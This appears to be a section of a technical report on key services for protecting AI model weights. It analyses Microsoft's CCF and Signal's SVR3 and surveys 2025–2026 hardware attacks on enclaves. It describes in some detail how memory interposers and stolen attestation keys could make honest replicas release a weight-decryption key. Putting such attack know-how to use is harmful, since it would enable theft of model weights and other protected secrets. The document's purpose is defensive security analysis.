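Each replica runs the application inside an enclave and writes every change to an append-only *ledger*, which its host stores on disk. The replica encrypts the application's data with a key called the *ledger secret* before the data leaves the enclave. Governance records stay unencrypted so outsiders can audit them.

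The design assumes that operators may be hostile and may control the host's operating system, network and disks. It also doesn't rely on any individual member, as long as the members are independent and have suitable voting rules. That condition could be hard for a single AI company to meet. If all the members are employees who use the same login system, an attacker who takes over that system might be able to cast every vote.

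CCF trusts the processor's manufacturer and the code inside the enclaves. Howard and colleagues also assume that operators won't attack the service's availability. That assumption excludes the operator that Wang and colleagues considered, who lets enclaves request keys while blocking the owner's attempt to remove a flawed enclave version.

CCF divides control over the service among several parties, but every trusted replica holds the full ledger secret in its enclave's memory, and a new replica receives a copy once it passes attestation. An attacker who can read one enclave's memory can therefore decrypt the whole ledger.

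### From proposal to ledger entry

The consortium's voting rules are a JavaScript program called the *constitution*. One function decides whether a proposal has enough votes, and another carries out the proposals that pass. The default constitution requires votes from more than half of the members. A consortium could instead give some members a veto, or let one member who is also an operator add and remove replicas alone. Members can also vote to change the constitution if it permits this, so anyone with enough votes can rewrite the rules.

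Howard and colleagues show how this works in a test with three replicas and three members. They killed the leader, and the remaining replicas elected a new one. Replacing the dead replica then took five ledger entries, with ordinary user requests in between:

1. Entry 198,408 lists a new replica as "pending". It has contacted the service but can't yet take part.
2. Entry 207,341 contains a member's proposal to trust the new replica and remove the dead one.
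3. Entry 208,098 records that member's vote in favour.
4. Entry 209,096 records a second member's vote. Two of three is a majority, so the same entry marks the proposal as accepted, the new replica as "trusted" and the dead one as "retiring".
5. Entry 210,844 marks the dead replica as "retired", and the operator can then discard it.

Members sign their proposals and votes, and the ledger stores the signatures. An operator can prepare a replacement machine but can't make the service trust it unless the constitution allows this.

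Members approve new code in the same way. A proposal adds the code's fingerprint to a list, and the service checks that list whenever a replica tries to join. Since a trusted replica receives the ledger secret, a majority that approves a malicious program gives that program access to all of the service's data. For this reason, Howard and colleagues advise members to check each proposal carefully.

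Checking each new release could become a burden. *Smart Casual Verification of the Confidential Consortium Framework* (Howard, Kuppe et al., 2024) reports that Microsoft releases a minor version or patch every 11 days on average. A consortium would have to vote on new code about 33 times a year to adopt every release, but skipping releases might leave it running code with known flaws.

These votes cover the service's own code. A key service also has a list of the model-running enclaves that may receive the key, and its developers would have to write the constitution so that changes to this list need a vote too.

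An accepted change becomes final only when it is committed. To save memory, the leader replies as soon as it has carried out a request, before the other replicas have a copy. The reply includes a transaction number that the user can look up later to check whether the change was committed. If the leader fails before the commit, the change may be lost, so an owner who removes a flawed enclave version should wait for the commit. Early replies are also risky for a service that sends out keys, because it can't take a key back if the transaction later fails.

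### Why CCF tolerates only crashes

Microsoft's *Consensus Protocol*, part of the project's documentation, says that CCF runs a modified version of Raft that tolerates crash faults. *CCF* (2019), an early technical report, described both crash-tolerant and Byzantine-tolerant versions, but Microsoft's *Add note on experimental pbft in docs* warned developers not to use the Byzantine version in production. The later documentation describes only the crash-tolerant protocol.

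Howard and colleagues prefer CCF's approach to Byzantine protocols, which often rely on two thirds of the participants being honest. They call that assumption unrealistic in a cloud where the parties don't all run their own machines. Byzantine protocols also require every replica to repeat each computation and get the same result, which makes general-purpose programming languages difficult to support.

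Wang and colleagues listed CCF among the systems that treat a hostile host like a crashed one, but it avoids the rollback attacks they found in Raft because a replica can never resume from its own disk. A replica that stops has to pass attestation again and join under a new identity, with the members' approval. As long as the enclaves aren't compromised, even an operator who controls every host can't restore an old policy while the service is running and can only shut it down.

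An attacker who breaks into one enclave may be able to both learn the key and change who receives it, however many replicas there are. In CCF, the leader carries out each request and the other replicas copy the outcome without repeating the work. If an attacker controlled the leader's enclave, they could apparently write a false policy, and the other replicas would store it.

### Speed

Howard and colleagues tested a simple logging application on five replicas in Microsoft's cloud:

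| Version | Writes per second | Reads per second |
|---|---|---|
| C++, inside SGX | 64,800 | 881,000 |
| C++, without enclaves | 118,000 | 1,240,000 |
| JavaScript, inside SGX | 15,700 | 90,700 |
| JavaScript, without enclaves | 33,700 | 219,000 |

SGX reduced the number of writes by 45 percent for C++ and 53 percent for JavaScript. In a separate test with one replica, a write took 1.2 to 1.3 milliseconds, or 2.3 when the replica also had to sign the ledger. These times are measured to the early reply, before the commit. Even the slowest version is probably much faster than a key service needs.

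Reads are faster because any replica can answer them without consulting the others. However, Howard and colleagues report in their 2024 paper that a leader that has not yet detected that it has been replaced can answer a read from old data. They consider this rare and acceptable for most applications, and had no plans to change it. A key service that treated key requests as reads might briefly release the key to an enclave version that the owner had just removed.

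### Recovering the ledger after most replicas fail

If a majority of the replicas fail at once, the rest can't commit changes. The consortium can then recover the service from a single copy of the ledger. An operator starts one or more new replicas in recovery mode with the old ledger files. These replicas can read the governance records but not the encrypted data. A member proposes opening the recovered service, and the others vote.

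The members also have to unlock the ledger secret. CCF encrypts that secret with a wrapping key and uses secret sharing to split the wrapping key among the members. It encrypts each member's share with that member's public key and stores the encrypted shares in the ledger. Once enough members have decrypted and submitted their shares, an enclave rebuilds the wrapping key, recovers the ledger secret and decrypts the data.

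Suppose a consortium has five members and needs three shares for recovery. Any two members learn nothing about the wrapping key by combining their shares, and under the default constitution they can't pass a proposal. They also can't block recovery, because the other three have enough shares and votes. If recovery needed all five shares, one member could block it by refusing or by losing a key. Howard and colleagues note that if too many members lose their keys, neither governance nor recovery is possible.

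The consortium can set the number of shares needed for recovery lower than the number of votes needed to change a policy. If two shares were enough, two of the five members could rebuild the wrapping key and expose the data, even though they couldn't change any policy. With a copy of the ledger, they could presumably do this on an ordinary computer, without an enclave. The operators store the ledger, so the members' private keys need at least as much protection as the model weights.

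Recovery can also restore an old policy. Howard and colleagues describe recovery as a best effort that may lose committed changes, since the surviving copy of the ledger may not be the latest. A hostile operator could shut down every replica and then supply a copy from before the owner removed a flawed enclave version. The recovered service has a new cryptographic identity, so users can tell that a recovery took place, but the identity doesn't show which entries are missing. To find out, members would need to check the ledger against some other record before they vote to reopen the service.

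### What a signed ledger can prove

CCF's ledger can provide part of that record. The leader regularly computes a fingerprint of the whole ledger, signs it and adds the signature as a new entry. Earlier entries become final only once the replicas have committed a signature that covers them.

The leader computes the fingerprint with a *Merkle tree*. It takes a fingerprint of each entry, then repeatedly combines the fingerprints in pairs until only one is left. A user can ask for a *receipt*, which contains the signature and the few fingerprints needed to recompute the final one from a single entry, about 20 for a ledger with a million entries. An owner who kept the receipt for a policy change could later prove that the change had been recorded at a particular position in the ledger, even if an operator had since supplied an older copy.

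The ledger can also show who was responsible for a bad decision. If members approve a program that leaks the key, an auditor can read their signed votes. *CCF*, the 2019 report, says that corrupt replicas can be blamed similarly, using the signed evidence they leave in the ledger.

But this kind of evidence comes too late to protect model weights. A bank that finds a fraudulent transfer in its ledger may be able to reverse it, but by the time an auditor discovers that a malicious program received the key, the thief may already have copied the weights. The prospect of being caught may deter a member who has a career to lose, but probably not an outsider using that member's stolen key.

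The auditor couldn't detect some thefts from the ledger. CCF doesn't record reads there, so a key service would have to write an entry each time it released a key if the owner wanted a complete log. Even then, an attacker who extracted the key from an enclave's memory wouldn't create an entry.

The stored ledger needs protection too. *Signing Transparency Service Security Assessment* (2025), by the security firm IOActive, reviews Microsoft's Signing Transparency service, which uses CCF to record the software Microsoft deploys. It points out that physical protection against tampering depends on keeping the ledger on storage that can't be overwritten. It also warns that someone who compromised both the enclave and the service during the initial setup could later make malicious changes that looked legitimate. The review didn't cover the hardware or the setup process.

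### One bug in every replica

Software bugs often cause related faults across replicas, but calculations of how many faults a group can survive usually assume that faults are independent. CCF's replicas run code from the same source, and attestation ensures that each one runs an approved version. If a bug causes a particular request to crash the leader, the same request may crash the next leader when the user tries again, so five replicas offer little more protection against such a bug than one.

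Howard and colleagues (2024) describe how Microsoft's engineers searched for bugs in the part of CCF that keeps the replicas in agreement. Like Wang and colleagues, the engineers ran a model checker on a formal description of the protocol. They also compared logs from tests of the real software with the description to find where the two differed. They found six serious bugs. Five could have broken the agreement between replicas, and the sixth could have stopped the service permanently.

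One bug affected elections held while the consortium was changing the set of replicas. A new leader should need a majority of both the old group and the new group, but CCF required only a majority of the two groups combined. Suppose five new machines are replacing three old ones. The five are a majority of all eight, so they could elect a leader alone, while two old machines that hadn't heard about the change elected another. The model checker took 48 hours on a 128-core computer to find the bug, which had caused no harm in production only because operators had been adding and removing replicas one at a time.

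Another bug could make a replica delete entries that the group had committed. In a key service, this might bring back a removed enclave version without any attacker. CCF's existing tests had triggered the bug, but they didn't check for the damage. In a third case, the engineers fixed a missing check, and the fix passed every test, but months later a simulation showed that it was unsafe. Howard and colleagues say it was luck that this fix never caused an incident.

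Microsoft fixed all six bugs before they affected users, and now runs these checks continuously as the software changes. This is good evidence that the consensus code is correct, although model checking does not prove it. The consensus code is also only about 2,200 of CCF's 63,000 lines.

IOActive found a bug in another part, the code that verifies attestations from AMD processors. Apparently because of a copying error, the code used the wrong data for two of the fields. Every replica running that code would make the same mistake, so having a second replica check the attestation wouldn't help. IOActive rated the bug as a medium risk and confirmed that Microsoft had fixed it. It found no other problem with a security impact and judged the software to be robust overall. Still, checking attestations is the main job of a key service, and a more serious error in the same code could release the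 key to the wrong program.

Veronese and colleagues wanted replicas to run different software to prevent such shared failures, but CCF has only one implementation. Its replicas may also share hardware flaws. The service IOActive examined was designed to run all three replicas on AMD's SEV-SNP. Microsoft has said that CCF 5.0.0 is the last version with long-term support for Intel's SGX, and that existing services can move to AMD without shutting down.

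### Key services on Azure

At least one key service does use CCF. Howard and colleagues list Microsoft's key management system for Privacy Sandbox among the applications built on the framework. That system supports private advertising auctions and was not built for model weights.

Microsoft also described a key service for AI in *Azure AI Confidential Inferencing*, published in September 2024. The service is part of a system for sending encrypted customer prompts to a model that runs in enclaves on AMD processors and Nvidia H100s. Microsoft presented parts of the system as plans and didn't say whether the key service runs on CCF.

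The key service creates the keys that protect the prompts and replaces them periodically. A customer encrypts a prompt with the current public key. The enclave gets the matching private key through much the same exchange that Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe, except that it presents a result from Microsoft's attestation service. It must also show receipts proving that its software and its rules for running programs are in a public ledger.

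Administrators can change the release policy, for example to install a security update. The article doesn't mention a vote on these changes, but the ledger is meant to record every one, so that outside auditors can check the full history and hold the administrators accountable. Microsoft argues that waiting for every customer to approve every update would be impractical, especially when an update is urgent. The company also says auditors won't always be able to read the source code, because some OpenAI models use proprietary software.

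This arrangement suits prompts better than weights. Before sending a prompt, a customer's software can check the current policy and refuse to continue if it looks wrong. A model's owner can't withhold the weights in the same way, because they are already in storage, encrypted, when an administrator changes the policy. The owner could learn from the ledger that the new policy allowed the wrong program to get the key, but only after the change had taken effect.

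The article doesn't describe how the service stores or releases a key for the weights. Elsewhere, Microsoft says more generally that confidential inferencing can protect a developer's model from the service's operators and the cloud provider. The Azure service has remained limited; *Attested, Transparent, Sovereign* (Russinovich, 2026), a presentation by Azure's chief technology officer, lists it as a preview for Whisper, OpenAI's speech-recognition model.

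The same presentation includes a diagram of the service that stores passkeys for Microsoft's Edge browser. The service uses Azure Confidential Ledger for account recovery data but keeps its own keys in a *hardware security module*, a dedicated device for protecting keys. In that product, at least, Microsoft uses the replicated ledger alongside a conventional key store.

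## Signal's key recovery system: splitting a secret across three clouds

In CCF, one broken enclave exposes the whole ledger, even if all the other replicas are secure. The messaging service Signal had the same problem with the system that lets people recover their accounts after losing a phone. To address it, Signal built Secure Value Recovery 3 (SVR3), which splits each user's secret across three types of enclave in three companies' clouds. According to *Secret Key Recovery in a Global-Scale End-to-End Encryption System* (Connell, Fang and colleagues, 2024), an attacker who breaks any two of the three still can't reconstruct the secret. Some of the researchers work at Signal, which later removed SVR3 from its software.

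### How one broken processor could expose every copy

Signal wants to store users' contacts and settings without being able to read them. A backup needs an encryption key, but most people can remember only something short, such as a four-digit PIN. If only a PIN protected the backup, a thief who stole it could try all 10,000 possible PINs in seconds or minutes.

The first version of the service therefore kept a random value for each user in an SGX enclave. The enclave released the value only for the right PIN and allowed only a few wrong guesses. As jlund explains in *Technology Preview for secure value recovery* (2019), on Signal's blog, the enclave couldn't keep the guess count on disk because an operator could roll it back there. Signal instead kept the data in memory and used Raft to replicate it across several enclaves. The replicas had to agree on the count. Otherwise, an operator could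 have used separate copies to get extra guesses, as in the forking attacks that ReplicaTEE guards against.

Replication protected the guess count, but it also created a new way to steal the data. Each new replica received the full database once its attestation showed that it was running the same program on a genuine SGX processor. The blog Cryptography Engineering pointed out that someone who extracted the attestation key from a single processor, even one that didn't belong to Signal, could pass off an ordinary program as an enclave. With the help of a compromised Signal administrator, the attacker could then copy the whole database to that program. Researchers had already extracted such keys from SGX twice.

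### Shares instead of copies

Secret sharing splits a secret among several machines so that none of them holds the whole secret. Suppose the secret is the number 12 and any two of three machines should be able to rebuild it. The owner picks a random number, say 5, and adds it to the secret once for the first machine, twice for the second and three times for the third, so the machines receive 17, 22 and 27. The first two can subtract 17 from 22 to get the random number, then subtract that from 17 to get 12. The 17 alone gives no information about the secret, because every possible secret fits with some random number. Real systems use very large numbers, and arithmetic that wraps around so that a share doesn't reveal anything about the secret's size.

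The owner has to choose between making the secret hard to steal and making it hard to lose:

| Arrangement | Machines an attacker must read | Machines the owner can lose |
|---|---|---|
| Three full copies | 1 | 2 |
| Three shares, any two needed | 2 | 1 |
| Three shares, all needed | 3 | 0 |

Researchers built replicated services on this principle without enclaves. CODEX, which Marsh and Schneider described in 2004, stores secrets encrypted under a public key and splits the matching private key among its servers. To retrieve a secret, an authorized client disguises the encrypted secret with a random factor, then several servers each do part of the decryption. The disguise keeps the servers from seeing the decrypted secret. A group of 3*f* + 1 servers can tolerate *f* malicious ones.

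COBRA, published by Vassantlal, Bessani and colleagues in 2022, adds secret sharing to Byzantine fault-tolerant replication. Sharing makes maintenance harder, because each replica holds different data and a restarted replica can't copy another's. In COBRA, the other replicas help it rebuild its share without learning the share themselves. They can also replace all the shares without changing the secret, so an attacker who steals one share before the replacement and another after it can't combine them to recover the secret.

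In both systems, an attacker who takes over enough servers gets the secret. SVR3 also puts each part of the secret inside an enclave, so taking over the servers isn't enough.

### Three clouds and three classes of attacker

SVR3 runs on Intel's SGX in Microsoft's cloud, AMD's SEV-SNP in Google's, and Nitro enclaves in Amazon's. Connell and colleagues treat each of these groups of machines as a separate trust domain. The production design has seven replicas in each cloud, each with a full copy of its domain's data. SVR3 uses secret sharing between clouds and copying within them. An attacker may need to break only three of the 21 replicas, but there must be one in each cloud, so the attacker has to defeat three different kinds of protection.

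The design considers three classes of attacker:

- An insider at Signal can start and stop machines and change the software, but has no physical access to the clouds.
- An attacker inside a cloud provider controls the physical machines there and can tamper with them.
- An outside hacker looks for a way in anywhere.

The insider at Signal corresponds roughly to an administrator at a model's owner. The attacker inside a cloud provider has the powers of both a cloud administrator and a technician with physical access.

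The claim that SVR3 survives the compromise of two domains depends on when the attacks happen. In the conference paper, Connell and colleagues assume that an attacker is unlikely to break all three domains in the time it takes to notice a flaw and replace the affected enclaves. In the full version, they instead count all attacks between *rekeyings*, in which a user's phone makes a new backup and the service deletes the old key. The second condition is more realistic because an attacker who steals a copy of the data from one domain can keep it after the data moves to a patched machine, and wait for flaws in the other two. Rekeying required users to enter their PIN again, although the designers planned to change this.

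### How independent the three domains are

Different processors and cloud providers reduce the chance that one flaw exposes everything, but the three domains still have several things in common.

Most importantly, Signal itself operates the system in all three clouds. Connell and colleagues considered dividing it among several organizations, but concluded that reliable and trustworthy ones are difficult and expensive to find. A Signal employee might therefore have administrator accounts in all three clouds. In that case, only the enclaves would protect the secrets from that employee.

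The domains also run essentially the same program, about 8,800 lines of C++. If an attacker found a bug that let them read the program's memory remotely, the same attack might work in all three clouds, and using different hardware wouldn't help much.

In June 2024, SVR3's Amazon and Microsoft servers both used Intel processors. Amazon's Nitro doesn't depend on SGX, and it gives each enclave its own processor cores, which makes some side-channel attacks harder, but a serious flaw in Intel's chips could conceivably have affected two of the three domains. The designers were evaluating Amazon's own processors for the Amazon servers.

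Finally, users have to trust the Signal app, which sees the PIN and the recovered secret. Signal publishes the app's source code so that outsiders can check it.

### How a PIN unlocks the secret

In the original service, the enclave stored a value computed from the user's PIN. If the same value had been stored in three clouds, an attacker who broke into any one of them could have tested every PIN against it. jlund recognized this problem in 2019 and suggested using an *oblivious pseudorandom function*, which SVR3 later adopted. It lets a phone and a server compute a result together without revealing the PIN or the result to the server.

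In outline, the phone turns the PIN into a number *P*, raises it to a random power *r* to hide it from the enclave, and sends the result. The enclave raises that result to a secret power *k*, which it created for this user, and sends back *P* to the power *rk*. The phone uses *r* to undo its first step, which leaves *P* to the power *k*. The real calculation uses a form of arithmetic in which nobody can feasibly work backwards to find the powers, so *k* stays hidden from the phone.

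To recover a secret, the user goes through four steps:

1. The user proves control of their phone number, for example with a code sent by text message. This stops strangers from using up the user's guesses.
2. The phone connects to an enclave in each cloud and checks the attestations against a list built into the app.
3. Each enclave increases its count for that user and carries out its part of the calculation.
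4. The phone combines the three results and rebuilds the secret.

The enclaves can't check whether a guess was right, so they count every attempt. Once a user's count reaches the limit, each honest domain deletes its key for that user. After a successful recovery, the user's phone can reset the count by making a new backup.

Each guess needs a response from all three clouds, so one uncompromised cloud is enough to enforce the guess limit. If the limit is 10, an attacker who has compromised the other two clouds gets 10 guesses, a 1 in 1,000 chance of finding a random four-digit PIN. The chance is higher if the user chose a common PIN.

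Connell and colleagues also give a formula for other arrangements. With *n* domains, a limit of *u* uses in each and *t* + 1 domains needed for a guess, an attacker gets at most *nu*/(*t* + 1) guesses, rounded down. If any two of three domains were enough, a limit of 10 uses per domain would allow 15 guesses, because the attacker could spread them over different pairs. But the proof assumes that every domain enforces its limit. An attacker who had broken one of the three could pair it with each of the others and get 20 guesses. SVR3 avoids this problem by requiring all three domains for each guess.

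An attacker who breaks all three domains still has to guess the PIN, but can do so on their own computers, where nothing limits the number of attempts.

### Rolling back memory while the enclave is running

Keeping data off the disk prevents rollback through old files, but someone with physical access can still attach a device between the processor and its memory. The device can record encrypted memory and put the old contents back later. The processor decrypts them normally because the encryption on these machines doesn't show whether the contents are current. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) reports that researchers have since attacked SGX with devices placed in the same position, on the generation of Intel processors that SVR3 used in Microsoft's cloud.

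Connell and colleagues call this a physical rollback attack. It is harder to detect than the rollbacks Dinis and colleagues studied, in which a replica restarts and can then mark its replies as suspicious. In a physical rollback, the enclave never restarts, so no start-up code runs to trigger that marking.

Rolling back a single leader is enough to defeat ordinary Raft. Suppose entry 101 in the log records a guess at someone's PIN. A malicious technician restores the leader's memory to the moment before that entry, and the leader writes a new guess as entry 101. The followers check the entry's position and term but not its contents, so they accept it. By repeating this, the technician can make any number of guesses while the recorded count barely increases.

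### Three additions to Raft

SVR3's version of Raft adds a *hash chain*, larger quorums and an extra round of messages.

In the hash chain, each log entry includes a fingerprint computed from its contents, position and term, and the previous entry's fingerprint. If a rolled-back leader writes a different entry 101, the new entry's fingerprint won't match the one the followers calculate, and they reject it. The attacker could still arrange an election among replicas that never received the original entry.

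Larger quorums protect against rollbacks. If an attacker may roll back *s* of *m* replicas, a quorum is (*m* + *s*)/2, rounded down, plus one. The production design has seven replicas and allows for two being rolled back. (7 + 2)/2 rounds down to four, so a quorum is five. Any two quorums of five share at least three replicas. The attacker can have rolled back only two of those, so at least one still has the original entry.

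A larger quorum also means that fewer replicas can fail before the service stops. With seven replicas, the choices include:

| Rollbacks allowed for | Quorum | Smallest overlap | Crashes tolerated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 1 | 3 |
| 2 | 5 | 3 | 2 |
| 4 | 6 | 5 | 1 |
| 6 | 7 | 7 | 0 |

SVR3's setting thus tolerates two crashes, one fewer than ordinary Raft. Connell and colleagues give the number of tolerated crashes as (*m* − *s*)/2, rounded down, but this is one too high when *m* − *s* is even. For example, it gives two for their test system, which had five replicas and allowed for one rollback. Their quorum formula required four votes in that system, so it could lose only one replica.

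Each enclave's attestation includes the setting, so a phone can detect that an administrator has lowered it and refuse to use a group with weaker protection than expected.

The extra messages are called the *promise round*. Once a quorum has stored an entry, the leader asks the followers to promise never to delete it, and commits the entry only when a quorum has promised. This blocks the kind of attack that Wang and colleagues found, in which a new leader overwrites a committed entry on other replicas. A replica that has promised to keep an entry won't delete it unless someone rolls back the replica itself. A new leader might still lack a committed entry, but it then can't commit anything else, so the service may stall but won't accept a conflicting history.

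Connell and colleagues prove that this version of Raft is safe as long as the attacker rolls back no more than *s* replicas in a cloud, but they do not prove that it keeps making progress.

#### When only part of the memory is old

A technician might restore an old copy of only the memory that holds one user's guess count and leave the log alone. To detect this, each replica keeps a Merkle tree, the same structure that CCF uses for its ledger. The tree covers the guess counts, the latest committed log entry and how much of the log the replica has processed. Before answering a request, the replica checks that they all match the tree's overall fingerprint. To avoid detection, an attacker who restores an old count would also have to restore the old log, which the changes to Raft are designed to prevent.

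This check has a weakness because it assumes that an attacker can replace memory only in whole pages, usually about 4,000 bytes. SVR3 copies everything it needs for a request onto one page, so the attacker can't swap part of it between the check and the answer. But the SGX and AMD processors that SVR3 used encrypt memory in 16-byte blocks, and the full paper says an attacker with physical access could replay those blocks.

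Connell and colleagues describe a solution in which the enclave repeats a step if anything interrupts it. They estimate it would add at most 36.6 milliseconds to a request. The software they tested didn't include it, and they couldn't implement it on Amazon's enclaves. The proof about Raft still holds, but it doesn't cover this difference between the assumed hardware and the real machines.

### What SVR3 gives up

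SVR3 isn't guaranteed to stay available during an attack. In the project's documentation, Signal says it would "happily discard every secret in the system rather than expose one". Recovering a secret requires all three domains to be working, so a single hostile cloud provider can block every recovery by switching off its machines. An insider at Signal could do the same.

Signal can accept this because most users still have their phones. If a domain fails completely, the app can use the secret stored on the phone to make a new backup elsewhere. Only people who lose their phone at around the same time lose the secret for good.

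Software updates also depend on the phones. A replica shares data only with replicas that have the same code fingerprint, so an administrator can't install a malicious version and transfer the old version's data to it. To move to a new version, Signal releases an app that recognizes the new fingerprint. Each phone then stores its secret with the new service, recovering it from the old one first if necessary. An app update takes about 90 days to reach everyone, so both services have to run during that time.

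Unlike in CCF, old code never passes data to new code, and outsiders can inspect the source code before phones start using it. But Signal can't update the enclave program quickly, so if researchers found a serious bug, some secrets could remain in the flawed version for weeks.

Updates to the processors' built-in software are quicker but still awkward, because installing one means restarting the machine, which erases its memory. So Signal has to add replicas on updated machines one by one and then shut down the old ones.

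### Cost, speed and what Signal deployed

Connell and colleagues' test system for 10 million users, with five replicas in each cloud, cost $2,110 a month in servers, or about $0.0025 per user per year. They estimated that the production system would cost $37,663 a month, or about $0.0009 per user per year, and could serve more than 500 million users. For a company protecting one set of weights, the total is more relevant than the cost per user. The test system's roughly $25,000 a year would be tiny compared with the cost of training a leading model.

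Storing a secret with replicas in several regions took about 365 milliseconds on average, and the researchers say that recovering one takes almost exactly as long. The phone spent about 69 percent of that time waiting for the servers and 30 percent checking attestations. With all the replicas in one region, average recovery times within a single cloud ranged from 32 milliseconds on AMD's enclaves to 98 on Intel's. These tests covered normal operation and did not measure resistance to attack.

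The paper calls SVR3 the first deployed system of its kind, but the deployment appears to have been short. When the paper came out in July 2024, Signal had released an initial version to millions of users and was still rolling out the full system. Signal had added support for the production SVR3 enclaves to the software library that its apps share. openSUSE's *File libsignal.changes of Package libsignal*, a Linux project's record of changes to that library, shows that in January 2025 Signal removed SVR3 from the parts the apps use. The entry for 3 April 2025 reads "Completely remove SVR3 support". Signal also deleted an SVR3 login field, which it described as deprecated, from its server code on 31 January 2025.

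Signal gave no reason in these notes. As of February 2026, it was still updating the production enclave for SVR2, the previous version. SVR2 uses the modified Raft but runs in a single trust domain, so it lacks SVR3's protection against a broken enclave type. The public record doesn't show how many users ever had a secret split across the three clouds, so Signal's experience at scale is mostly evidence for replication inside one cloud.

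For message history, Signal instead relies partly on users to keep a key. Its newer backups use a random 64-character recovery key that the phone generates and that is too long to guess. According to MacRumors' *Signal Private Messenger Rolls Out Secure Backups for iPhone* (2025), Signal can't help anyone who loses it. Another enclave service, SVR-B, provides a separate value for decrypting these backups, according to openSUSE's change record.

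### Why a key for model weights is a harder case

SVR3 rebuilds a small secret on its owner's phone. Nobody at Signal or the cloud providers should have access to that phone, and if malware takes it over, only one user is affected. A key for model weights has to reach an enclave on someone else's machine, and that enclave then holds the whole key and the decrypted weights. Even if the key is stored in three parts, once a model is running, an attacker needs to break only the enclave that runs it.

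In SVR3, the phone checks the enclaves' attestations, but the enclaves don't check what software the phone is running. A key service for model weights, by contrast, has to check that the enclave requesting the key is genuine. If an attacker could forge an attestation for the type of hardware that runs the model, services in three clouds might all accept it and release their shares. Using different hardware for the key service wouldn't prevent this.

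SVR3 also has nothing like a key service's release policy. It mainly stores the number of guesses each user has made, and users' phones carry their own lists of approved enclaves. A key service needs an up-to-date list of approved model programs in every trust domain that holds a share. SVR3's rollback protections could be useful for such a list, but Connell and colleagues tested them only with guess counts. The PIN and the limit on guesses matter much less for a key service, because the key to the weights can be long and random from the start.

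Availability is also a bigger concern for model weights than for account recovery. A person might recover an account once every few years, but a company may start new copies of a model throughout the day. If each copy needed shares from all three clouds, an outage in any one of them would stop new copies from loading. Requiring only two shares would let copies load while one cloud is down, but an attacker would then need to compromise only two clouds.

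A model's owner would also need a substitute for the copies of secrets that phones keep in Signal's system. Signal can discard a flawed service and have millions of phones store their secrets again because each phone still has its own. If the owner kept a complete key as a backup, the people with access to it could decrypt the weights without attacking any of the clouds. Palaemon can avoid that risk by generating a key that no employee sees, but then no one outside the service can restore the key if the service loses it.

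## Physical attacks and misdirected attestation, 2025 and 2026

A key service relies mainly on attestation to tell whether a program asking for the key is running in a genuine enclave, so even a replicated service that works as designed can send the key to someone with a forged attestation. Since September 2025, researchers have shown that someone who can open a server can steal a key that signs attestations, or get the hardware to sign a false attestation, using parts that cost less than $1,000. Other researchers have forged attestations on AMD processors with software alone.

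### Four attacks on server memory

Four recent attacks use an *interposer*, a small circuit board that sits between the processor and a memory module. SVR3's designers tried to guard against similar devices. Some interposers only record the encrypted data as it passes, while others interfere with it.

KU Leuven announced the first of these attacks, Battering RAM, which its researchers developed with the University of Birmingham. According to SecurityWeek's *WireTap Attack Breaks Intel SGX Security*, a team from Georgia Tech and Purdue University built WireTap. The team then extended it to newer machines in *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026). In September 2026, a group that included some of the Battering RAM researchers published *DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026). Two of the attacks work on DDR4, the memory in older servers, and two on DDR5, its successor.

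| Attack | Hardware | Cost of parts | What the researchers obtained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM | Intel SGX and AMD SEV-SNP with DDR4 | Under €50 | Protected data |
| WireTap | Intel SGX with DDR4 | Under $1,000 | An attestation key |
| TEE.fail | Intel SGX and TDX and AMD SEV-SNP, with DDR5 | Under $1,000 | An Intel attestation key, and signing keys from a protected AMD virtual machine |
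| DDRop | Intel SGX and TDX and AMD SEV-SNP, with DDR5 | $159 | On TDX, another customer's memory and false attestations |

These prices exclude labour and research, but they are far below what people used to assume. Chuang and colleagues say earlier work put the cost of recording memory traffic at around $170,000. They recorded it themselves with second-hand equipment and simple soldering tools.

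All four attacks exploit a compromise chip makers made to protect more memory. Intel's older SGX processors for PCs varied the encryption with each write to memory and could detect old data. According to Chuang and colleagues, Intel dropped these protections on servers when it raised the limit on encrypted memory from 512 megabytes to 1 terabyte. On current servers, the same data at the same address always looks the same when encrypted, so an observer can recognise repeated values without the key.

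Replacing that encryption would require new hardware. The Battering RAM researchers confirmed that software and firmware updates can't fix the problem, SecurityWeek reports. Chuang and colleagues report that Intel has indicated it can't update the memory encryption in its existing processors. In *TEE Anchor*, Sakurai (2026) of Acompany, a Japanese company that develops enclave software, considers it unrealistic to wait for a robust hardware fix.

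### What a stolen attestation key can do

An Intel server uses a certification key to certify the keys that sign its SGX and TDX attestations. Intel certifies this key in turn. Chuang and colleagues extracted one from a machine that Intel rated as fully up to date. With it, they could forge any SGX or TDX attestation for programs running outside an enclave. An owner who accepted only fully patched machines would still have accepted these forgeries.

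The researchers also got past Nvidia's checks. They combined a forged TDX attestation with a genuine Nvidia attestation from a different computer, and presented the graphics processor as their own. They could then run a language model chat application that passed both checks without enclave protection. The attack worked because nothing reliably tied the graphics processor to the machine it was presented as part of. A key service that requests evidence from both the CPU and the graphics processor, as the Weight Custody Manifest allows, therefore needs to verify that they belong to the same machine.

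AMD's newest processors hide encrypted memory from the host's software, which stops some earlier attacks but doesn't stop someone from recording the memory traffic directly. Chuang and colleagues extracted signing keys from OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, inside a protected virtual machine, even though OpenSSL's programmers had designed the code to resist timing attacks.

### Why honest replicas release the key

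Suppose seven replicas hold the key to a model's weights, five must approve each release, and all seven are honest and intact. An attacker with an ordinary computer uses a stolen attestation key to sign a false attestation, which contains the fingerprint of an approved program and the attacker's own public key. Each replica finds a valid signature, a certificate that traces back to Intel and a fingerprint on the approved list. The replicas vote to release the key to the weights and encrypt it with the attacker's public key, so only the attacker can read it.

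The attacker didn't have to compromise any of the replicas. Agreement protocols make replicas reach the same decision from the same evidence. Here the evidence is false, so requiring all seven votes or splitting the key into shares would make no difference. A challenge wouldn't help either, since a forger can include it in the false attestation.

The attacker still needs a copy of the encrypted weights and a way to reach the key service. Someone with access to the storage may already have both. The service would probably log a normal release to an approved enclave, so the attack might not raise an alarm.

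A similar attack has worked on the test network of a real replicated system, Secret Network. This blockchain runs its contracts in SGX enclaves to keep their data private, and all of its main machines share one master key. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a post on an Ethereum research forum, reports that the WireTap researchers used a forged attestation to join the test network, which then sent them the secret seed that its members share. They had extracted the attestation key in less than 45 minutes.

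TEE.fail read a private key from the memory of one machine's enclave and used it to obtain Secret Network's master key, without forging an attestation.

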